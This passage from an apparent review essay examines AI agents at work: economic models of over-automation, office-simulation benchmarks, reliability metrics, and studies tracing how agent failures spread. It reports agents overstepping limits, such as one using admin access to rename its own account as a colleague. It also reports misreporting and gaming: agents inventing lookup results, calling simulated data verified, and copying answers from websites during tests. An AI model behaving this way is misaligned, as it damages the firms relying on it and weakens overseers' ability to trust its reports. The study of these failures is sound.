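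The model's predicted loss of quality depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the AI is less accurate than the worker, since otherwise unchecked delegation wouldn't lower the success rate. The second is that the worker's interests differ from her employer's. If they were the same and she knew how accurate the AI was, she would delegate only when it helped them both. The model also simplifies partial delegation, which is why the switch from manual work to full delegation is sudden. Without that simplification, the switch is more gradual, but quality still falls.

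*Delegation and Verification Under AI* applies its model to radiology data, which it describes as an illustration rather than a validation. One clinician's answers matched the experts' on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with AI, which took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. The clinician seems to have accepted lower quality for less effort, as the model describes, but there were only 38 cases, so the two scores differ by just two cases. The fitted model also classes this clinician as someone who would choose to work by hand, so this is a poor example of over-delegation. The paper acknowledges that the model covers a single worker at one point in time, without learning or loss of skill.

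### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms would automate more than is good for society even if agents never made mistakes. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and some of that lost spending would have gone to the firm's competitors.

The model has $N$ identical firms selling in one sector. A job costs $w$ when a person does it and $c$ when AI does, so automating it saves $s = w - c$. Displaced workers recover a share $\eta$ of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a share $\lambda$ of their income in the sector, while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing there. Each automated job therefore costs the sector

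$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

in sales. The firms share all sales equally, so the firm that automates the job bears only $\ell/N$ of this. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and if a firm has already automated a share $a$ of its jobs, fitting AI to the next one costs $ka$.

This example uses the paper's illustrative values and an invented wage of $50,000. AI costs 30% of the wage, so each automated job saves $35,000. The displaced worker recovers 30% of her pay and loses $35,000 of income, half of which she would have spent in the sector. With ten firms, the firm that dismissed her loses $1,750 of the resulting $17,500 in lost sales, and its rivals lose the other $15,750. The firm keeps automating until the next job costs $33,250 to integrate. If the ten firms chose a common rate to maximise their combined profit, they would stop when that cost reached $17,500.

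In general, the rate that firms choose separately (the *equilibrium* rate) and the rate that they would choose together (the *cooperative* rate) are

$$a_{\text{eq}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad a_{\text{coop}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

and the automation gap between them is

$$a_{\text{eq}} - a_{\text{coop}} = \frac{\ell}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

A monopolist automates at the efficient rate, because it bears the whole loss of sales itself. As the number of firms grows, each one's share of the loss shrinks towards zero. In the example, competitive firms then automate at a rate of $35,000/k$, twice the efficient rate of $17,500/k$. If $k$ is $50,000, they automate 70% of jobs instead of 35%.

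The competitive rate is twice the cooperative rate only while both are below 100%. If $k$ is $25,000, competitive firms automate everything and the cooperative rate is 70%. If $k$ is $17,500 or less, both rates are 100%.

"Efficient" here means best for the firms' combined profit, with no weight on workers. At the 70% rate, integration costs and lost sales cancel all of the savings, and firms earn exactly what they would have earned if none had automated. Workers' income falls by 49%, compared with 24.5% at the cooperative rate. A firm that knows this would still choose the 70% rate, because its most profitable rate is the same whatever its rivals do. If it alone automates less, it still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it gives up some of its own savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a tax on each automated job equal to the loss imposed on rivals ($15,750 in the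 ten-firm case) would bring firms down to the cooperative rate. A universal basic income wouldn't, because in their model it raises sales by the same amount however many jobs a firm automates.

The result depends on displaced workers not recovering all their income, and on owners spending less of their income in the sector than workers do. Dropping the extreme assumption that owners spend nothing there makes little difference in a market with many firms. If owners in the ten-firm example spent half their profits in the sector, the equilibrium rate would fall only from 66.5% to about 63.6%.

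A bigger weakness is that the model measures welfare by adding up wages and profits in money, which leaves out what customers save when prices fall. In the basic version, firms produce the same amount after automating and sell it at a lower price, so some of the "lost" sales revenue is a saving for customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a version of this point when they extend the model to AI that produces more than a person does.

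Nobody can yet measure the gap from real data. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite 1993 research in which displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, which supports the assumption that their earnings do not fully recover. But the parameter values they use are illustrative, and they accept that AI may so far have displaced too few workers for the effect to show. They propose looking for falling profits during mass layoffs. Ordinary recessions produce the same pattern, so a convincing test would have to rule out a recession as the cause.

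### Learning, reputation and slow adjustment

Firms learn from their mistakes, as those that reversed staff cuts presumably did. Learning works well against private over-automation when errors are frequent and someone notices them, but badly when the expensive error comes once in five years or the supply of skilled reviewers shrinks over a decade. It doesn't help with the layoff trap, because a firm that understands the trap perfectly still does best by automating.

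Contracts and reputation can turn harm to others into a cost for the firm. A supplier who charges interest on late payments makes the company pay for at least some of the trouble its agent caused. But whoever is harmed has to notice the harm and know who caused it, which is difficult with a leak of personal data, for example. Catalini and colleagues want stronger liability rules for this reason. Reputation does not prevent the layoff trap, because the product is as good as before.

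An employer can also change its staff's incentives. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a fixed increase in the worker's reward for success improves results for some workers and worsens them for others, because the money comes out of the employer's gain. Paying workers directly for checking narrows the range of cases in which quality falls, but the employer must be able to observe whether they are really checking. Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers, so an employer could easily end up paying for the appearance of checking.

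Slow adjustment reduces the damage. Doubling the integration cost $k$ halves the automation gap when both rates are below 100%, and gives displaced workers more time to find jobs. Wages may also fall as people lose work, which makes automation less attractive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that lower wages narrow the gap but don't close it as long as firms still find automation worthwhile. They also point out that firms can't easily undo large investments in AI, so a slow start doesn't guarantee a correction later.

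The same models can also explain why some firms automate too little. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, automation increases sales across the sector, but the firm that pays for it receives only a fraction of the increase. Suppose workers in the earlier example end up earning 20% more than before. Competitive firms would still automate 70% of jobs, but the cooperative rate would be 80%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think displaced workers could end up earning more, because past technologies often eventually raised wages, but they consider it normal for workers to recover only part of their lost income.

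Workers who underestimate the AI do tasks by hand that they could profitably delegate and check. A company can therefore automate too little and too much at the same time. It might keep clerks on routine matching that an agent would do well, while letting another agent release payments without anyone's approval.

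## Tests of agents in simulated workplaces

The models in the last section assume a success rate for the agent, which researchers measure in simulated offices where emails don't reach real people. In WorkBench, a test first published in 2024, the office has a calendar with 300 events, an inbox with 500 emails, 500 records of website traffic, a list of 200 customers and a project board with 300 tasks. One instruction is to book a meeting with a colleague if he has overdue work. The agent has 26 tools for reading and changing the records, and can take at most 20 steps.

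When the agent stops, a program compares the records with the correct final state. The agent may take any route to that state, and no second model has to judge the work. The program counts a wrong action as a harmful side effect and a job left undone as a harmless failure.

The researchers also set the number of tasks, so they know the exposure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that organisations rarely record exposure for AI systems in use.

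### WorkBench in 2024 and 2026

In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) gave the 690 WorkBench tasks to 24 models released between March 2023 and June 2026. The best agent of 2024, built on GPT-4, had completed 43% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects in 26%. The best in 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% and caused harmful side effects in 1.9%.

Those two sets of figures come from different versions of the test. Styles and Miller corrected tasks that had wrong answers or misleading instructions. One task told the agent to postpone a meeting by two hours, which broke the rule that no meeting may end after 6 pm, and an agent that correctly refused was marked wrong. They ran GPT-4 the same way on both versions, and it scored 49% on the old one and 57% on the new one. The fairer comparison is therefore between 57% and 97.7%. Even that comparison may overstate the newer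 models' progress, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and could have been in their training data. Styles and Miller treat the measured gain as an upper bound on real progress.

They also write that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways", but their own figures contradict this. Fable 5 failed 16 tasks and did harm in 13 of them. The last column below comes from the same subtraction for other models:

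| Model | Completed | Harmful side effects | Cost per task | Share of failures that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | $0.182 | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | $0.206 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.003 | 73% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% | $0.307 | 58% |
| GPT-4 (2024 version) | 43% | 26% | not reported | 46% |

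A likely reason is that GPT-4 often failed by writing a command in a format the software couldn't read, so nothing happened. The 2026 set-up removes that kind of failure, and most of the remaining failures are agents doing the wrong thing. For a company deciding whether to keep a human check, the greater chance that each error does damage partly offsets the fall in the number of errors.

In the table, Qwen3.5 costs about 35 cents less per task than Fable 5 but causes harmful side effects in 19.5 more tasks per hundred. If nobody checks the work, Qwen3.5 is cheaper overall only when a harmful side effect costs less than about $1.80 on average, not counting the cost of its harmless failures.

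The remaining errors are surprisingly basic. One model was asked to book a catch-up meeting if a colleague had overdue tasks. It found two tasks due that day, treated them as overdue and booked the meeting. Another had to compare the growth of two website measures, but compared a percentage with a raw number. Several search tools return at most five results, and models sometimes treat those five as the complete list, even though the tools' instructions explain the limit. An invoice agent that made this mistake when checking for duplicates would miss a duplicate that came sixth in the results and pay it again.

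### Rules that conflict and conditions that change

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a messier workplace than WorkBench does, built from the procedures of an international payments company. It has 50 tasks, 601 business tools that the agent must find for itself, and 789 documents that mix outdated rules with current ones. Another language model plays the customer, who reveals facts only when the agent asks and must approve particular transactions. Conditions change during the task. In one case, the deadline for booking a priority delivery passes before the warehouse confirms the goods, so an agent that waits for that confirmation can no longer deliver on time.

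The grading program checks the agent's steps as well as the final result, which catches violations that a comparison of final states would miss. For example, if an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20, an agent that pays out the whole $60 has broken the rule, even if a refund later restores the balance.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of its runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. Both models came out after Styles and Miller's test, so the low scores reflect harder tasks rather than older models. In most failed runs, the agent left work unfinished. Opus 5 broke a rule about procedure or protected records in only 2 of 50 runs, and GPT-6 Sol in 8 of 150. In five of those eight, GPT-6 Sol still achieved what the customer wanted, so those runs would have passed a test that checked only whether the goal was met.

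In one experiment, a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded in 43.3% of runs under normal conditions, 50.0% when the researchers gave it the right documents, and 70.0% when the customer's first message contained everything the customer knew. This suggests that the agent's main weakness was in getting facts from the customer and keeping track of them, more than in finding the rules. Wan and colleagues' agents, which hardly ever asked a question when they were stuck, seem to have had a similar problem.

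### Actions that are wrong only because of what came before

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether automatic checks on agents detect actions that break company policy only because of earlier steps. For example, sending a draft campaign to an outside marketing platform is routine, unless an earlier step put confidential prices into the draft. The test has 100 such cases, each paired with one in which the same final action is allowed. Its scores measure the checks, so they don't show how often agents commit such breaches.

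A model that saw only the last action caught 9% of the breaches. It caught 96% when it also received the earlier steps and had to work out what the draft contained, who had approved it and where it was going. With this added context, it wrongly stopped about 6% of the matching harmless cases. Access to the earlier steps was not enough by itself, since a rule-based filter that read them still missed 92% of the breaches. The best ready-made safeguard missed 39%.

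The 9% was bound to be low, since Cong and colleagues selected breaches that nobody could recognise from a single action. People face the same difficulty when, for example, a manager approves payments on a screen that shows only the supplier, the amount and the account number. That manager has about as much information as the model that caught 9%.

Cong and colleagues also audited a real company's marketing agent for four weeks. It did well by the usual measures, completing 92% of its tasks with policy violations in 8% of outcomes. When they took the earlier steps into account, a breach remained in 61% of risky runs. They calculated this share from risky runs only, not all the agent's work, and included drafts that had not yet been sent.

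### A year of running a shop

The tests described so far end when the agent finishes a task, but companies also give agents ongoing work. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 to run up to four online shops for a simulated year. The agent researches the market, bargains with suppliers, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. About a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent. The software deletes the oldest messages once the record grows too long, so the agent can't see the whole year at once. Only 20 of the agent's own notes are safe from deletion.

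Over five simulated years per model, GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the 18 models, with an average final balance of ¥1,431,425, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have had no reason to check its supplier payments. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at bargaining and avoiding fraud but middling on profit. Four models went bankrupt in at least one of their five years.

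The agents mostly didn't learn from experience either. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same product from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices over the year. This weakens the hope that agents will improve on the job as a human clerk does, although price is only one thing a buyer learns about. Most of Fan's team work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model ranked first among the models that anyone can download.

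### Whether an agent succeeds every time

A single attempt at each task doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of its BizAgentBench runs, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 20 of the 50 tasks. It must therefore have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for at least 16 tasks. A company that tried each of those 16 tasks once before going live could easily have approved the agent for work it can't do reliably.

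*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability using four ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering. *Consistency* is whether repeated attempts turn out the same way. *Robustness* is whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* depends on how often and how badly it breaks rules.

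The main consistency score uses the share $p$ of attempts at a task that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at one quarter, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives

$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{1/4} = (2p-1)^2$$

Suppose an airline's agent handles the same refund request five times and approves it three times. Then $p$ is 0.6 and the score is $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$. Four approvals would score 0.36, and five approvals or none would score 1. The score for the whole test is the average of its task scores.

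Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore score very differently. An agent that always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40 has a consistency of 1, while one that succeeds on three of five attempts at every task has a consistency of 0.04. The first is much easier to manage, because the company can keep the 40 tasks for people. But the score is rough with only five attempts per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0.

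For robustness, the researchers divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9. For predictability, they square the gap between the agent's confidence and the result. An agent that claims 90% confidence incurs a penalty of 0.81 if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. For safety, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from one. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare but severe harm. The safety score can itself hide such harm, since an agent that made an error of the worst class on one invoice in a thousand would score 0.999.

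One study tested 15 models on 165 open-ended questions that require web browsing and work with files, and on 26 customer-service tasks at a simulated airline. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the open-ended questions, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund.

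Reliability lags behind accuracy, but by somewhat less than the raw scores suggest. On the leaderboard in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, the least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and still has a reliability score of 0.69. This is partly because failing every time counts as consistent, and partly because robustness compares an agent only with its own poor baseline. The best scores are 80.0% for accuracy and 0.87 for reliability. Measured from the least accurate agent's scores, the best accuracy score closes 76% of the gap to a perfect score, and the best reliability score closes 58%.

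The researchers call their findings tentative in *New Paper*, an AI as Normal Technology post about the study. They estimate that in unsupervised high-stakes work, the pattern of failures will matter until accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. At 99.9%, a company that handles 10,000 invoices a year would still get ten wrong.

### How much of the work people must review

Agents have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the open-ended questions they have not become better at predicting which tasks they will get wrong. A company that wants to check only the doubtful cases needs the second skill. An agent that is 80% confident on every task, and right 80% of the time, does not help a reviewer choose which ones to check.

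READY, the test of agents that audit patient records, measures this skill by its price in human work. If an agent's stated confidence falls below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues then look for the threshold that reaches a target with the least review. Write $r$ for the share of cases that go to review, $a$ for the agent's accuracy on the rest and $h$ for the reviewer's accuracy. The accuracy of agent and reviewer together is

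$$(1-r)\,a + r\,h$$

In an invented example, two agents each get 75 of 100 cases right, a reviewer gets 90% right, and the target is 80 correct cases. The first agent's confidence doesn't predict which cases it got right, so each review adds an expected 0.15 correct cases, and reaching the target takes about 33 reviews. The second agent is right on only half of the 20 cases it is least confident about. Reviewing one of those adds an expected 0.4 correct cases, so about 13 reviews are enough.

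GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 therefore needed very different amounts of review, despite almost equal accuracy. At $2 a review, the gap of 9.6 percentage points would cost a company about $1,900 for every 10,000 cases. Scale AI's *Introducing READY* reports almost no correlation between the 16 systems' accuracy and how well they sorted cases (a coefficient of −0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus was among the least accurate but sorted its cases best. A company that picks its agent from an accuracy ranking may therefore pay for more review than it needs.

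The review shares depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that a reviewer gets 90% of the cases passed on by the agents right. No clinician reviewed those cases to test this. They were the cases that were hardest for the agents, and they may be hard for a reviewer too.

Scale AI also reports that every system needs full human review once the target reaches about 85%. This result follows mostly from the study's set-up. Chatrath and colleagues choose each threshold with a five-point safety margin, so a target of 85% means aiming for 90%, which is the accuracy they assume for the reviewer. Any agent whose accepted work is less than 90% accurate would then need review of every case. With more accurate reviewers, the same agents could meet a higher target.

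### What a simulated office leaves out

None of these scores can be used as an estimate of a company's own failure rate, partly because the mix of tasks differs. An agent that gets 99% of routine cases right and 60% of difficult ones would score 79.5% on a test where half the cases are difficult, but 98.2% at a company where only 2% are. The tasks in BizAgentBench were chosen for their conflicting rules and tight deadlines, so its 64% probably understates success on ordinary payments work. WorkBench may overstate success, since a real inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam, and Styles and Miller call its completion rates optimistic for that reason.

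WorkBench also does not measure the cost of a harmful side effect, which the break-even condition requires. It reports how often such effects occur, but it counts an email to the wrong person the same way whether it contains a lunch invitation or the payroll.

Access rights also differ. Every agent in WorkBench has the same 26 tools, none of which can take money out of a bank account. A company can prevent some of the harm by giving its agent fewer permissions, or it can let the agent work through an employee's account that has far more access than the job requires.

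There are also no colleagues to notice a meeting that makes no sense and cancel it, as someone in a real office might. On the other hand, the simulated customer in BizAgentBench answers factual questions consistently from a script, while real customers forget things and change their minds. Styles and Miller give no score for office workers doing the same 690 tasks, so even a harm rate of 1.9% doesn't show whether replacing those workers would be over-automation.

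Tests can also have unintended flaws. The Princeton researchers found many cases of agents going straight to a website that held the answers to the open-ended questions, and have since blocked such sites. Valid results can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about reliability holds only for the exact system tested, and that changing the model, instructions or tools calls for retesting the parts affected. A company that switches to a newer model every few months would have to retest about as often.

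## Studies of failed runs: how errors spread and whether they can be traced

Tests in a simulated office show how often an agent fails, but not how each failure happened. To learn that, researchers read the log of the run, or *trajectory*, which records, step by step, the instructions the agent received, the text it wrote, the tools it used and the results they returned. When an agent processes an invoice, the log might show it opening a PDF at step 2, writing down a supplier's name at step 4 and releasing a payment at step 20.

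Researchers then mark where something first went wrong, which later steps used the result, and when anyone noticed. They borrow three terms from engineering. A *fault* is a possible cause, such as misreading the supplier's name. An *error* is the wrong state that follows, in this case a false entry in the agent's notes. A *failure* occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it should, in this case when it makes the wrong payment sixteen steps after the fault.

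### One run from first error to final damage

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how an agent built on Amazon's Nova Pro model handled a task in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator.

The agent opened the user administration page with its second browser action. Seven actions later it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, none of which helped. It opened a private chat with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". After that, it answered all 81 prompts to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

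The fault was the agent's decision to change the staff directory instead of searching it. The lasting error was its belief that Alex had received the question, even though the screen showed two Alex Turners in the directory and Mike Chen's name in the chat header. The task was left unfinished, and the shared system contained a false name that resetting the agent would not have corrected.

The log has 201 entries, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who saw just those two changes would probably have spotted the problem at once. An account without administrator rights would have prevented the renaming, but not the message.

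### Where errors enter and how long they last

The same study examines 95 other failed runs, in which several agents shared a task. Eighty-eight come from Who&When, a public benchmark of failed attempts at research questions, and seven from another public collection. An AI model, Claude, read each log and filled in a form with 38 fields. The researchers report no measure of agreement between Claude and human annotators on these forms. But for the 88 Who&When runs, they compared the step where Claude judged that the error began with the step in existing human labels, and the two were at most one step apart in 59% of runs.

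Errors in the Who&When runs usually started early. The median starting point was 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was about two-thirds of the run. A company that checks only the final output is therefore checking far from where errors usually start.

In 40 of the 95 runs, the agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In 25 it made something up, such as the result of a lookup it never performed, and in 10 it misread or dropped something it had seen. In 10 runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the other agents never received the actual question.

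The study sorts what happened next into seven patterns, and a run can show several of them. The invoice examples here are invented.

| Pattern | Invoice example | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the agent keeps a wrong item and uses it again | It notes the wrong supplier and relies on the note when it pays | 74 |
| Observability debt: diagnosis needs information that is missing | Nobody can tell which document the account number came from | 44 |
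| Repeated exposure: a longer run gives more chances for an error | It opens 40 documents and can misread any of them | 38 |
| Drift: the agent moves away from its goal, plan or rules | It starts by paying approved invoices and ends by paying all small ones | 36 |
| Cascade: one error influences several later events | A wrong match closes an order, blocks a later invoice and distorts a budget | 23 |
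| Resource exhaustion: the run uses up its time or budget | It repeats a failed search until it reaches its step limit | 18 |
| External impact: damage remains after the agent is reset | The money has left the bank | 0 |

The study uses *cascade* more narrowly than usual and classes much of what others would call a cascading error as contamination. The distinction matters because wrong items persisted in 78% of the failed runs but branched into several later problems in only 24%. The study found no external impact because its tasks gave agents almost no opportunity to change a shared system, so these runs can't show how often agents cause damage that a company can't undo.

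### Unused evidence and the controls that could have reached it

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

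An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The usual response was a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully removed the error. Often the agent changed its next action but kept the assumption behind it, so it soon got stuck again. The sample partly explains this finding, because it includes only failed runs, and a run in which the response worked would probably have succeeded.

Claude also judged which controls were in a position to catch each error. A separate judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, a written task contract fixed at the start in 67%, a check of the agent's assumptions against the outside system before it acted in 43%, and human review in 33%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls, so the percentages show where a control might help, not how many failures it would prevent.

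Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but someone would first have had to notice the error, and the copy doesn't help with that. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have gone wrong again.

### Faults in the surrounding software

The ordinary software that connects an agent's model to its tools also has bugs. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 public software projects for building or running agents. They sampled 385 faults proportionally from four kinds of project and sorted them by hand into 34 types.

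The largest group, 155 faults, concerned infrastructure, such as incompatible software versions and poor handling of errors. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its context and memory, and 62 its tools and connections to other systems. Mismatched data formats were the most common root cause, accounting for 28.0% of the faults with a coded cause. For example, a model might write an amount as text where the payment software requires a number. Changes in other software that the project depended on were the second most common cause, at 21.9%.

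Shah and colleagues then looked for links between faults, symptoms and causes. They measured each link by its *confidence*, the share of cases with one feature that also had the other. Of 28 failures to install required software, 26 came from changed dependencies, a confidence of 93%. Of 24 cases in which an agent behaved strangely, 12 came from trouble keeping track of its state, a confidence of 50%.

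Both figures are well above the overall shares of those causes, 21.9% and 14.1%, so the symptoms help with diagnosis, but they help most with the least worrying failures. An agent that can't be installed can't make any payments, while one that behaves strangely may keep running, and the cause of its behavior is harder to guess. Shah and colleagues also note that these links don't prove causation.

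The sample favours faults that people can trace, because it came from closed reports and accepted fixes and the filtering was meant to remove problems that nobody could reproduce. When 145 developers reviewed the list of faults, most found that it covered what they had encountered, but one wanted a clearer place for output that "looks correct but is logically wrong". A correctly formatted payment to the wrong supplier is an example of such output.

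### When several agents share the work

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced a widely used list of failures between agents. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 logs from seven systems into 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups these types fall into. *System design issues* covers agents that violate their task or role, or lack a rule for stopping. *Inter-agent misalignment* covers lost or ignored information and teams that drift from the task. *Task verification* covers missing and mistaken checks.

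Three people agreed closely on how to apply the labels, but they tested this on only 15 logs, and an AI model labelled the full set. *Maat* (2026) reports that the percentages for individual types changed between revisions of the work, so older figures may still be in circulation.

Knowing the type of a failure also isn't enough to identify its cause. In the study of 95 runs, Claude found mistaken checks in 44. The failure began with a wrong decision in 16 of those runs, something made up in another 16, a corrupted handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A company that added a checker in response to all 44 would still have to decide what it should check.

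Mistaken checks happen in successful runs too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found them in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Reading only GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs would therefore exaggerate how often mistaken checks lead to failure.

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argued that better models alone won't solve these problems because the organisation of the agents matters too. An experiment in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports the point about organisation. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the experiment planted faults in messages between agents across 29,000 runs. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of tasks, because the correct information could reach the other agents by another path. Teams arranged as a chain or a hierarchy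 completed about 3%. An invoice process has the chain structure if each agent passes its output to the next.

### Naming the responsible agent and step

To keep a failure from recurring, a company needs to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can find that step. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, and people labeled each one with the responsible agent and the *decisive error*.

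Let $\tau$ be the original run, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow correctly. Write $Z = 1$ for a failed run and $Z = 0$ for a successful one. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes a log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. At that pace, tracing the 1,820 faulty invoices in the earlier example would take more than 800 hours, although an invoice log might be easier to read.

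Zhang and colleagues gave a model the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the error. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step of the error. For runs of Magentic-One, a carefully designed system with longer logs, the best step accuracy was 8.8%. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in a run and picking any of its steps counts as correct, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes.

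Accuracy has since improved a good deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from which others. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through the map, and estimates which correction would have made the run succeed. On Who&When, this method identified the right agent in up to 72.3% of runs and the right step in up to 52.7%.

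Much of the gain seems to come from newer models. When Deng and colleagues reran the 2025 methods on 2026 models, the best method found the right step in 37.5% of runs. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because Zhang and colleagues averaged tests in which the model had the correct answer to the task with tests in which it didn't. Newer models also don't always do well. In *ReCast* (2026), three 2026 models that judged logs one step at a time scored between 11% and 32% on Who&When and a similar benchmark.

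Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on Who&When Pro, a later, less realistic benchmark built by planting errors in runs. A model that was just shown the whole log already scored about 70% on it. Planted errors can also leave clues. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data that revealed where the errors were, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that simple predictors using surface cues could match a language model on such benchmarks.

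Real logs can be much harder to trace. On LongRCA, a benchmark of long runs, the root cause lies a median of 48 steps before the end. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports the best accuracy on LongRCA as 13.2% in one place and 24.1% in another, both far below 80%.

The human labels in Who&When can mislead as well. In 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the script running the test then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25. That agent may have made a real mistake earlier, but a company that acted only on the label would fix that agent and not the crash.

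### Why the cause can remain unclear

A failure often requires more than one mistake. Suppose an agent misreads a bank account at step 3, and at step 12 a second agent skips checking the account against the supplier's file. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the payment to the wrong account. The rule in Who&When selects step 3 because it came first, but fixing step 12 might be more useful, since it would also catch other wrong accounts. In the 95-run study, 34 runs had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

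If two errors would each have caused the failure alone, correcting only one does not prevent it. The definition avoids this problem by assuming that no errors follow the correction, but a real agent could still make them.

Agents also don't behave exactly the same way on every run. Suppose an engineer corrects step 3, restarts the run from there, and the payment comes out right. If uncorrected restarts also come out right six times in ten, her one success is very little evidence that the correction helped. She needs many restarts of both kinds. If 54 of 60 corrected restarts succeed, compared with 36 of 60 uncorrected ones, the step clearly matters, but other things still affect the result. Some newer methods use reruns like these, whereas Deng and colleagues' method only uses a model to predict how they would turn out.

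*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that runs that go wrong frequently finish without any error signal from which to start tracing the cause. It also reports that AI judges given the same answers and definitions disagreed about the cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that people investigating a real failure often lack the correct answer that a benchmark can supply.

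The log may also be wrong or incomplete. Shah and colleagues found one program that recorded false database figures and another that hid deletion errors. When the agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only its own part of the record. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues' list came from agents that shared a workspace, and describes further failures that arise only when agents keep private information. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, that some of these failures are beyond any single organisation's controls.

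### What an agent reports about its own work

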